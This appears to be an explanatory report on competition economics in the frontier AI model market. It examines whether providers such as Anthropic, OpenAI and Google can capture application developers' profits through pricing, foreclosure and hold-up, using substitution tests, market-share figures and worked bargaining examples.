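# Whether frontier AI model providers become bottleneck suppliers that capture the profits of the businesses built on them

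## What model providers sell, who builds on it, and what a bottleneck is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These model providers sell finished products, such as the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. They also sell access to the models themselves, which other businesses use to build products ranging from coding assistants to legal research tools. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, reports that about half of the startups in the Winter 2024 and Spring 2025 intakes of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, were building AI applications, most of them on frontier models.

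A long-standing concern in competition policy is that when many businesses depend on an input that few companies supply, the suppliers may be able to take the profits those businesses earn. A supplier that also sells a competing product may gain even more by denying rivals the input. Whether this concern applies to frontier models depends on how the models reach their users, who gets paid along the way, and how easily a business can change supplier.

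### From chips to applications

Four layers of companies are involved in making an AI product. Chip designers, above all Nvidia, supply the processors. Cloud computing companies, the largest being Amazon, Google and Microsoft, fill data centres with those chips and rent out the computing power. Model providers use that power to train and run their models. Application developers turn the models into products. In the case of ChatGPT, OpenAI built both the application and the underlying GPT models, which it trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Economists call the supply of an input "upstream" and the market for products made with it "downstream", so model access is upstream of coding assistants and legal tools.

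Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, add companies that collect or own training data to the supply chain. They describe a fully competitive chain as one in which each layer has several rivals and no company works in more than one layer. In reality, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, run clouds, offer models and own major applications, which is called vertical integration. Among the independent providers, Microsoft also holds a stake in OpenAI, and all three have invested in Anthropic.

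According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) points out that those three companies are also Anthropic's investors, computing suppliers and competitors. Anthropic also expects to pay SpaceX, which sells the rival Grok models, up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. So a company that looks like a gatekeeper to a small software developer is itself a dependent customer of larger companies, and some of what it earns from the developer goes to them.

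Providers of closed-weight models keep the model's parameters, or "weights", private, so developers must keep buying access to use the model. Publishers of open-weight models release the parameters, which developers can download, modify and run on their own or rented machines. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and the French company Mistral all publish open-weight models. Some open models are still restricted, as Meta has required heavy users of its Llama models to sign a licence.

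### What happens to one request, and who gets paid

A developer reaches a closed-weight model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The provider bills by the token, a short piece of text that is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word (Anthropic, *Pricing*). Providers charge separately for input (everything the developer sends) and output (everything the model produces). Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The company's small, fast model, Haiku 4.5, costs $1 and $5.

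Suppose a programmer asks a coding application to fix a bug.

1. The programmer types the instruction. The programmer, or an employer, pays the application developer, often through a flat monthly subscription.
2. The application collects the relevant files, adds its own standing instructions and a list of tools that the model can use, and sends the bundle through the API. The provider charges the developer for every input token, including the tool list.
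3. The model, running on machines that the provider controls or rents, returns either an answer or a command, such as opening another file or running the tests. The provider charges for these output tokens at the higher rate.
4. The application carries out the command and sends back the result along with the conversation so far. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the bug is gone. Because the same text goes up again and again, providers offer a steep discount on input that they have already stored, a practice known as caching.
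5. The repaired code appears on the programmer's screen. The developer owes the provider for all the tokens, the provider owes its cloud suppliers for the computing, and the cloud suppliers have already paid for the chips.

In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 25 cents for the input and 37.5 cents for the output, plus 8 cents if Anthropic also hosts the software that runs the loop. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input costs 7 cents instead of 25.

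Harder jobs cost far more, and the price per token is a poor guide to the total cost. Franzen compares two Anthropic models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at one of its settings. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at maximum effort it averaged $12.82 per task for nearly the same score. Fable at maximum effort averaged $44.70 and scored lower than it had at a cheaper setting. If a developer charged a flat $20 a month, about three tasks at $6.72 each would use up a subscriber's fee. The fee stays fixed while the developer's costs change with usage and the provider's rates, so those rates matter a great deal to anyone building on the API.

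Developers sometimes buy models through a cloud company. They can buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, for example, and the cloud company bills them. Anthropic also runs versions of its service on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, where it sets the token rates and the cloud's marketplace handles billing. Fried notes that the cloud companies collect both a computing charge and a platform fee. A programmer's dollar can therefore go to the developer, then to Amazon, then to Anthropic, and partly back to Amazon for computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that computing and infrastructure took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

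Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts case by case, so a large developer may pay less than the list price, and its competitors cannot see how much less.

### The supplier is also a competitor

Each of the main American providers sells applications in markets where its API customers also sell. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) described the business products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in March 2026. SpaceX also became the owner of a coding tool in August, when it completed its purchase of Cursor (Cursor, 2026).

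| Provider | Models | Some of its own applications |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude family, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Claude (chatbot), Claude Code (coding), Cowork (office work, with plugins for law and finance) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 family | ChatGPT (chatbot), Codex (coding), Frontier (a platform on which companies build and oversee automated workflows) |
| Google | Gemini 4 family | AI Overviews in Google Search, Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity (coding), Gemini Enterprise (business applications) |
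| SpaceX | Grok family | Cursor (coding) |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Vibes (AI-generated video) |

Amazon and Microsoft both resell other companies' models. Amazon also has its own Nova models, and Microsoft sells assistants under the Copilot name.

The overlap has gone furthest in coding. Programmers already had AI coding tools such as Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot when Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. Cursor ran largely on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic was now competing with one of its best customers. About a year later, the three products had roughly equal shares of the market. Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor with models. The three leading coding tools of early 2026 now all belong to companies that sell or resell frontier models.

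Law and finance may be next. When Anthropic released its plugins for those fields in February 2026, shares fell sharply in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialist information and software to lawyers and financial firms. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law firms will still want an outside vendor to monitor and validate software for consequential work. That caution seems likely, but it is unclear which vendor the firms will choose.

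Many companies compete with their own customers. Amazon competes with the merchants on its site, and Apple with the developers in its app store. This creates a conflict because the supplier controls something its rivals need. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft have all been accused of giving their own products an advantage on their platforms. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product without its approval.

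### Why providers sell applications

The most common explanation is that selling models may become a low-margin business because rival models are converging. Mary Meeker, an internet analyst, argued in 2025 that any well-funded competitor can quickly copy an advance, and Sasan Goodarzi, the chief executive of the software company Intuit, has called large language models commodities. Buyers who see little difference between products choose on price, and competition then pushes the price down towards cost.

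J.P. Morgan estimated that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return on a projected $5 trillion of infrastructure. If model sales cannot bring in that much, the money has to come from products that customers find more distinctive than the models. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, concluded in January 2026 that providers need revenue from applications to justify what they spend on data centres, chips and energy.

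The 2026 evidence only partly supports the view that model access is a commodity. Prices are falling: Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than the model it replaced, and Meta charges half of Fable's rate for Muse Wonder. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, expects open-weight models to push prices down further. But Anthropic made an operating profit of 8% in the second quarter, after paying to train new models, which is more than one would expect from a pure commodity business. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September, so its customers will pay for the newest model, at least until a newer one arrives. The 8% covers both the API and Anthropic's applications, so it is weak evidence of the margin on model access alone. The second quarter was also the only profitable one among those Anthropic disclosed.

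Providers would have reasons to sell applications even if model margins stayed healthy. Lorica observes that Anthropic's business customers are moving beyond the API to finished products such as Claude Code and Cowork, so a provider that sold only the API would miss that spending. A provider that owns the application can also steer every request to its own model, whereas some independent applications let users switch between several companies' models. It also pays no supplier's markup on its tokens. Application developers have similar reasons to build their own models. Cursor told its users that joining SpaceX would give it the computing power to build stronger models that cost less to run.

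The low-margin argument is in tension with the fear of bottlenecks. If models are interchangeable and cheap, a provider that raises its price or refuses a customer loses the sale to a rival. Brookings holds both views, and accepts that a refusal might well fail to block developers today because they can switch to another provider. It still worries that the few large providers might all refuse the same developers, now that those providers are all pursuing the same business customers.

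### Surplus, bottlenecks and foreclosure

The surplus from a product is the value that buyers place on it minus the cost of making it, and it is shared among buyers, the application developer and the model provider. A bottleneck input is one that downstream rivals need and cannot replace at reasonable cost. Foreclosure means weakening rivals' ability to compete by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers.

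A valley has several coal mines and one railway line out. If a ton of coal costs $60 to dig and haul and is worth $100 to a buyer in the city, the surplus is $40. Since no mine can sell without the line, the railway can raise its freight rate until it has most of that surplus. If the railway then buys one of the mines and delays or refuses to carry the other mines' coal, it forecloses them.

Frontier models differ from that line because there are several of them. The argument is over the words "at reasonable cost". Brookings pointed out that a developer cut off by one provider could turn to equally capable models from another, or to cheap open-weight models from China. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that even a brief lead can matter. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another pulls ahead for a few months and has monopoly power while it leads. A substitute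 may arrive too late for a startup whose rivals have the better model during those months.

Three questions about a provider need separate answers: whether it can take a developer's profit through the price it charges, whether it would gain by excluding the developer, and whether the law or some available remedy changes either answer. A railway that owns no mine can charge heavily for freight and still want every mine in the valley open, because each one pays it. A provider with its own application may instead gain by excluding a rival developer. If it earns little on tokens, it loses little by turning the rival away, and the sales its own application picks up could be worth more. The legal question is separate because a refusal to supply can ruin a developer and still be legal.

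Judging whether a provider is a bottleneck starts with how much money and quality a particular developer would lose by moving to another model. The next step is to estimate how the provider and the developer split the surplus at current prices, and then whether excluding a rival would win the provider more in application sales than it would lose in model sales. These estimates can be checked against what providers actually do, including open cut-offs and less visible differences in price, quality or early access to new models. It is worth asking what American, European or British law forbids, and which remedy, if any, would do more good than harm, only after these steps.

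## Testing whether an application has a real substitute

An application has a real substitute for its model if the developer could switch to another model without losing too much money or too many customers. The test has four steps.

1. Name the task and the quality it needs.
2. List the models that reach that quality.
3. Estimate how much it would cost to move to one of them, and how long it would take.
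4. Ask whether the current provider could profit from a small, lasting price rise, or whether it would lose too many customers.

The fourth and last step is the hypothetical monopolist test, which competition authorities use to decide which products belong in one market. A developer can do the first three steps from its own records, but this one depends on how other customers would behave, and there is less evidence on that.

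### The quality a task needs

Some tasks require only a fixed level of quality. Once a tool that translates product listings has an accurate model, a more capable one adds little. For other tasks, the required quality rises as competitors improve. Programmers compare coding assistants, so when one assistant gets a better model, its rivals need a better one too.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability different users buy. They used usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, and company records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of the four work at Microsoft and one at Amazon. They scored models on a composite index of benchmarks. The best model of December 2025 scored above 0.7. Programming requests went to models averaging 0.51, and translation requests to models averaging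 0.32. Only about a tenth of all tokens came from models scoring above 0.6, so most of the work on OpenRouter was done without the best model available.

Spending is more concentrated on the leading models. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracks the AI purchases of American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate spending platform. In October 2026, 69.5% of the spending went to the leading model lines of Anthropic and OpenAI. The businesses that spend the most on models apparently want the best ones, even if most requests could go to other models.

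### Which models reach it

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1. If performance on a developer's task tracks that index, the developer had three suppliers of closed models to choose from.

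Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counts the days an open model takes to match an earlier frontier score. By that measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

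The difference between those two matters to any developer whose customers refuse Chinese models. Brookings noted in March that large companies' own software teams made little use of these models, although startups did. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. So a developer can have considerably fewer usable models than a leaderboard lists.

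The gap also varies by task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model further behind on cybersecurity tasks than the general average. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI security institute estimated the gap at four to seven months in August. Some of the strongest security models are available only to selected customers, and a developer may find no equivalent for them.

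Task length matters as well. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. Open and closed models could both handle tasks of up to about eight hours. At first, only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open models followed about four months later. During that lag, a developer of a tool that fixes one bug at a time could have switched to an open model, but a developer of an agent that works alone for a day could not. Mozilla promotes open software, but its estimate of a 4.4-month lag is close to Epoch's.

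A single figure for the gap between open and closed models should only be a starting point. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that such a figure hides which capabilities the open models have and which they lack. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, make a similar point about comparisons over time, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era. They also judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. The most reliable list of substitutes comes from running candidate models on a few hundred of the application's own past requests.

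### What it costs to move

The connection itself is easy to change. OpenRouter puts hundreds of models behind one interface, and a developer can name a fallback model in case the first one fails. Demirer and colleagues conclude that such aggregators lower switching costs and increase competition. Demand for them is growing, and the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, according to *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*, a blog post by the software vendor DualEntry.

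The rest of the work of switching models takes longer. Developers write instructions to suit one model's behavior, sometimes train it further on their own data, and check its output against what their customers expect. They have to redo much of this for a new model.

Suppose a developer pays a provider $100,000 a month and could switch to another model of the same price and quality. Adapting the application would take two engineers six weeks and cost $60,000, including test runs. If the provider raises its price by 5%, the developer pays an extra $5,000 a month, so switching would take a year to pay for itself. Few developers would switch, since a newer model will probably arrive before then. After a 20% rise, switching would pay for itself in three months. If the provider cuts the developer off, the developer loses $60,000 plus any customers who leave during the six weeks. So a developer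 may accept a small price rise even if it has a good enough substitute to survive a cut-off.

Aggregators do not remove all of this cost. OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases at the time of the study, more than the 5% rise in the example. It also cannot sell a closed model without its owner's consent.

Open-weight models are safer from that risk. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that each had at least ten companies hosting them, so no single host could shut a developer out. But *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists ways a request can go wrong at one host and not at another host of the same model, including timeouts, truncated text, badly formed output and a drift in quality. It estimates how much developers gain in cost and speed by routing between hosts, but does not establish that the answers are equally good.

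Developers who already spread their work over several models should find it easy to switch. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that this practice, called multi-homing, was common among applications on OpenRouter. Later Azure records are weaker evidence of easy switching. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these companies still gave over 90% of their usage to one model. The researchers interpret this as experimentation. The figures also overstate how many companies use several *providers*, because OpenAI made nearly all the popular models on Azure in that period, and a company using two OpenAI models counts as multi-homing.

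Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Only 11% had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, according to BigDATAwire (2025).

### Whether a price rise would pay

In the hypothetical monopolist test, an analyst starts with one product and asks whether its seller could profit from a price rise of about 5%, usually lasting about a year. If the rise would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch, the analyst adds the closest substitute and asks whether one company selling both could profit from the same rise. The analyst repeats this until the answer is yes. The resulting group is the market, and it contains the substitutes that really limit the price.

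The calculation needs two numbers: the share of sales the seller can afford to lose, and the share it would actually lose.

The first, the critical loss, is simple arithmetic. Suppose a provider sells 1,000 units a day at $10 each, and each unit costs it $5 in computing. It earns $5,000 a day towards its fixed costs. After a 5% rise it earns $5.50 on each unit, so it needs to sell only 909 units to earn the same $5,000. It can lose 9.1% of its sales before the rise stops paying. In general,

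critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin),

where both are percentages of the original price and the margin is price minus the cost of serving one more unit. Here that is 5 ÷ (5 + 50).

| Margin | Critical loss, 5% rise | Critical loss, 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so 50% is a reasonable first guess at the margin. If some of that computing was used for training, whose cost does not grow with sales, the true margin is higher and the critical loss is lower.

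The second number is harder to get because providers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, got around this by grouping models into 20 products, such as one provider's flagship models, whose average prices do change. Using 27 weeks of data up to February 2026, he estimated that a 1% price rise cuts a product's use by about 0.78%. A 5% rise would then lose about 3.9% of sales, well under the critical loss of 9.1%. On these numbers, a single provider's flagship models would be a market of their own, and the provider would have real power over price.

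That result is doubtful. If a 1% price rise lost a provider less than 1% of its sales, raising the price would increase revenue and reduce serving costs, so a profit-maximizing provider would already have done it. Either providers are holding prices down to win customers, or the estimate of lost sales is too low.

Several features of the thesis suggest that its estimate is too low. A group's average price changes when users switch between models in the group, even if no model's price has changed. Lisk also had to assume a size for the whole market, and assuming a smaller one raises the estimate to 1.10. Weekly data may also miss customers who need months to switch. In the 50% example, the price rise is unprofitable only if a 1% increase loses more than about 1.8% of sales.

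The other estimates have similar problems. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the more expensive models were often better, so the comparison mixes price with quality. Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing companies that host the same open model, and found that a 1% higher price went with 1.11% less use. One would expect a much larger response when the model is the same. Differences between hosts explain some of the weak response, but it also suggests that short-run figures understate the effect of a lasting price rise.

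Lisk's finding about where customers go is more robust. When one product's price rises by 10%, use of a typical product in the same group (open or closed models) rises by about 1.3%, while use of a typical product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. This ratio of about 15 to 1 hardly changed when he altered the assumed size of the market. So in early 2026 the closest substitute for a closed model was another closed model, and the market was probably closed models as a group. Since then open models have improved, and their share of American companies' token use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, so the boundary between the two groups may be weakening.

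### What the market shares add

A provider's market share is easier to find than its customers' likely response to a price rise, and people often use it instead. The most widely quoted shares come from Menlo Ventures (2025), which put Anthropic at 40% of enterprise API spending at the end of 2025, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%.

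The market is becoming more concentrated, as measured by the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The three leaders alone contributed about 2,770 in 2025, roughly the total for a market of three or four equal sellers. By September 2026 they contributed about 4,070, which corresponds to between two and three equal sellers.

The lead has also changed hands. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled from 12% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2024). By mid-2025, OpenAI's share had fallen to 25%. Menlo has described these figures as shares of usage in some reports and shares of spending in others, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, OpenAI's estimated share halved within two years.

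Since only 11% of buyers changed provider in a year, most of that shift must have come from new spending. Enterprise API spending more than doubled in the first half of 2025. New work went to whichever model was best at the time, while existing work mostly stayed with its current provider. If growth slows, market shares could become much more stable than they have been.

There are several reasons to be careful with Menlo's numbers. Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic, which its survey ranks first. Its 2026 figures come from a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies in January 2026 and found OpenAI ahead, with about 56% of spending (a16z's *Leaders gainers and unexpected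 winners in the enterprise AI arms race*).

Brookings also applies the 40/27/21 split to a $37 billion market, as do Ramzanali and Rajan. Menlo's $37 billion covers all enterprise spending on generative AI, and more than half of it went to applications, so the three companies divide a much smaller market. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) compared published estimates of enterprise AI revenue and found that the largest was about 40 times the smallest.

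Other ways of counting give other leaders.

- Kharazian counts businesses that pay a provider anything at all. In October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which is nearly a tie.
- Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey from August that asked which platform companies mainly build their agents on. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%.

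Both are compatible with Menlo's figures. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so spending shares mostly reflect the choices of a small group of technology and finance companies.

Shares of spending also understate the use of cheap substitutes. Open models had 19% of tokens in 2026 but only 4% of spending, because they cost about 13 cents per million tokens and closed models cost about 70 cents, according to 岳. A developer looking only at the 4% would conclude that hardly anyone finds open models usable.

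Translation is the clearest example of how little a model's market share can reveal about whether it has substitutes. In the OpenRouter data, translation was the most concentrated task category, with a concentration index close to 8,000, but it also used the least capable models. One model did most of the work, though many others could have done it. Programming looks more competitive, with an index between 3,000 and 5,000, but far fewer models could have taken over its hardest work.

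### Whether one provider ends up with everything

The price-rise test describes the current market, which some economists and lawyers expect to narrow to fewer providers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, where one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Training a model costs a great deal and running it costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. If training costs $2 billion and a company sells a quadrillion tokens, training adds $2 to the average cost of each million tokens. If two companies split those sales and each pays $2 billion for training, it adds $4.

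Vipra and Korinek add that one company can make several models more cheaply than several companies can, that an early leader keeps its customers, and that talent, data and chips are scarce. Tejas Narechania, a law professor, had made a similar case in 2022 about machine learning in general. Researchers at RAND examined the conditions for natural monopoly in 2024. Ramzanali and Rajan cite all of them.

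Some of what Vipra and Korinek expected has held up. They expected fierce competition behind the frontier, which fits the many cheap open models now available. They also allowed for a small number of leading producers rather than just one, which is a fair description of 2026. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models in December 2025, the same number as in April, compared with 75 developers of open ones.

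The prediction that one provider would keep its lead has held up less well. OpenAI was clearly ahead when the prediction was made, but it has since lost the enterprise lead to Anthropic, and two companies now share the top of the capability index. SpaceX is also gaining ground. In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid for SpaceX's AI products, up from 4.1% a month earlier.

Two of the paper's premises look weaker now. Running models is expensive when agents use millions of tokens, so more of the cost grows with sales. Training is also hardly a one-off cost when customers want a new model every few months. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than about six months old, so an early lead fades quickly unless the company keeps paying to develop new ones. The high cost of each new model may still reduce the number of competitors, and the rise in concentration since 2025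 is also consistent with that. The evidence so far favours a small group of providers that take turns leading.

Developers may not be protected even if model providers take turns in the lead, a worry Ramzanali and Rajan raise in describing a "serial monopoly." They add that a short lead compounds when technology moves fast, and that the lead could stop changing hands if models become better than people at improving models.

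The 2025 records give this some support in coding. The most popular programming model on OpenRouter changed every few months, from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 to 4 as each was released, but programmers widely preferred Anthropic's models until xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 arrived in late August. If Anthropic had refused a coding startup access to Claude in the spring of 2025, the startup would have spent months with a model its customers liked less, while companies were choosing their first coding tools.

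How much a lead of three or four months hurts an application depends on how quickly its customers choose a supplier. If they sign annual contracts and renewals are spread over the year, about a quarter to a third of them choose while the lead lasts. If they pay monthly, they can all leave within weeks, but they can also come back. The harm is worst in a new market, where buyers pick a product for the first time and then stay. The lead does little harm to applications whose work only has to meet a fixed standard, such as translation, because a better model elsewhere gives their customers little reason to leave.

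### Defining the market by today's best model

Defining the market as access to the best available model is an easy mistake. It makes the leading provider a monopolist by definition, even though another company may take the lead next quarter. It also assumes that every application needs the best model, when most requests on OpenRouter go to models well below it.

A price rise counts as lasting if it holds for about a year, but open models reach today's frontier scores in three to seven months. A provider that raised the price of one fixed model would therefore face an open equivalent, at a fraction of the price, before the year was over. It can keep charging more only if it keeps releasing models that customers prefer, so the test should also cover whether customers would pay more for its next models.

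The opposite mistake is to find too many substitutes. Customers may be willing to switch only because today's price is already high. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. Buyers did switch between them, but critics argued that they did so because the manufacturer, du Pont, had already raised its price so far. A provider that charges its most profitable price will always earn less if it raises the price further, however much market power it has. A wide margin on each token suggests that the price may already be high, so the analyst should also ask what customers would do if it were closer to cost.

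Benchmarks can mislead in the same direction. Two models can tie on a general benchmark and still differ on a company's own contracts or code, and the developer will find out only after switching. A written pass mark helps with both mistakes. A legal research tool might require that the model find the controlling case in 95 of 100 past queries, for at most 50 cents per query. Every model that passes is a substitute, whatever its place on a leaderboard. When a new model comes out, the developer can run the same queries again, and raise the mark only if customers have started to expect more.

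## Working out who keeps the money

A developer that knows its best substitute can work out the most its current provider could charge. Suppose that provider has the best model, and customers would pay 100 a month for an application that runs on it. They would pay only 80 if the application ran on a rival model, which costs the developer 15. The developer could keep 65 by switching, so it will stay only if it keeps at least 65. Its current provider can therefore charge at most 35.

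Economists call the 65 the developer's outside option. If the rival model improves until customers would pay 98, the outside option rises to 83 and the leader's cap falls to 17. In general,

highest price = rival's price + extra value from the better model,

which gives 15 + 20 before the rival improves and 15 + 2 afterwards. The leader's own model is equally good in both cases.

If the rival disappears, the leader can charge up to 100, unless the developer has another way to make money. A legal research company that could earn 30 by going back to selling its old database would pay at most 70.

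| Developer's best alternative | What it keeps that way | Leader's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Rival model, application worth 80, price 15 | 65 | 35 |
| Same rival, price cut to 5 | 75 | 25 |
| Improved rival, application worth 98, price 15 | 83 | 17 |
| Old product without a model, worth 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |

If the developer also pays 20 a month for staff and hosting whichever option it chooses, only the last of the five caps changes. It becomes 80, because the developer would close rather than run at a loss.

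The price falls between the provider's cost of serving the developer and the cap. If serving costs 10, the two sides have 25 to bargain over when the cap is 35, but only 7 when it is 17. Large customers are better placed to bargain. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10%, though the top five together still supplied about a quarter. A customer that supplies 12% of revenue can ask for large concessions. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so a developer that spends $100,000 will mostly pay the asking price.

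Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can hold prices down without winning market share. If so, their 4% share of spending greatly understates their effect on the price of closed models.

### When applications compete with each other

So far the developer has been able to charge its customers the full 100. Most cannot, because other developers sell something similar.

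Suppose ten developers build nearly identical applications on the leader's model. Each pays 17 for the model and 8 for everything else. If one of them charges 60, another can win its customers by charging 50, and the price falls towards 25. A user who would have paid 100 then keeps 75. The developers keep almost nothing, and the provider still gets 17.

The provider cannot collect the 75, because a higher price would send the developers to the rival model at 15. Without that rival, the provider could raise its price to 92. All ten developers would pass the increase on, users would pay 100, and the whole 75 would go to the provider. So a crowded application market passes gains on to users only while model providers also compete. A developer's profits can also be thin because of its own competitors, even when the provider takes no more than before.

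Competition on quality may affect profits differently from competition on price. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider that sells to two competing applications. Policies that strengthened competition on quality always raised the provider's profit and cut the applications' profits, while users gained. Policies that strengthened price competition could instead raise the applications' profits and cut the provider's. The quality result probably arises because applications improve by paying the provider to train its AI model further on their data, so competing on quality means buying more from the provider. Because the paper assumes a single provider, neither application can threaten to leave, which makes the provider stronger than most are today.

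AI may also create less value to divide than its sellers hope. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that AI had cut costs by less than 10% at 40% of them. Customers who save little won't keep paying the same price for long, whichever model the product uses.

### When the terms worsen after the developer has invested

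A developer has the most bargaining power with a model provider before it builds on the provider's model. In what economists call hold-up, one side invests in a relationship and the other then worsens the terms, knowing the investment is worth less elsewhere.

Suppose the cap is 17 a month and adapting the application to either model costs 120. Before the developer has adapted to either model, it can choose freely, so the leader must offer 17 or less. Once the developer has adapted to the leader's model, moving to the rival would cost another 120. The leader can then charge 27 a month, because the extra 10 a month adds up to no more than that switching cost over a year.

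On these numbers, hold-up is a limited danger. The developer with a $100,000 monthly bill and a $60,000 switching cost could lose about 5% of its annual bill to it. The danger grows if switching takes many months or loses customers. It also grows if the developer cannot wait a year to recover the switching cost, because it will then put up with a larger price rise before leaving.

Hold-up can begin without a high price. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed a provider that faces a new competitor in the second of two periods. As a developer uses the provider's model, it learns to adapt that model more cheaply. The provider sets a fee and chooses how much documentation, tooling and other reusable material to publish. This material helps the developer now but makes a rival model easier to adopt later. The provider's best strategy depends on how much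 the developer learns.

- With little learning, the provider charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the developer leave when the competitor arrives.
- With more learning, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that leaving is harder.
- With a lot of learning, it charges a low fee at first. The developer builds more on the model, becomes attached to it, and pays in the second period.

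A low introductory price can therefore be a bad sign for developers whose experience won't carry over to another model. Xu and colleagues also found that providers have more trouble keeping developers whose experience does carry over. This is theory, with no data on actual contracts, but before accepting a discount, developers can usefully ask how much of their work they could still use with another model.

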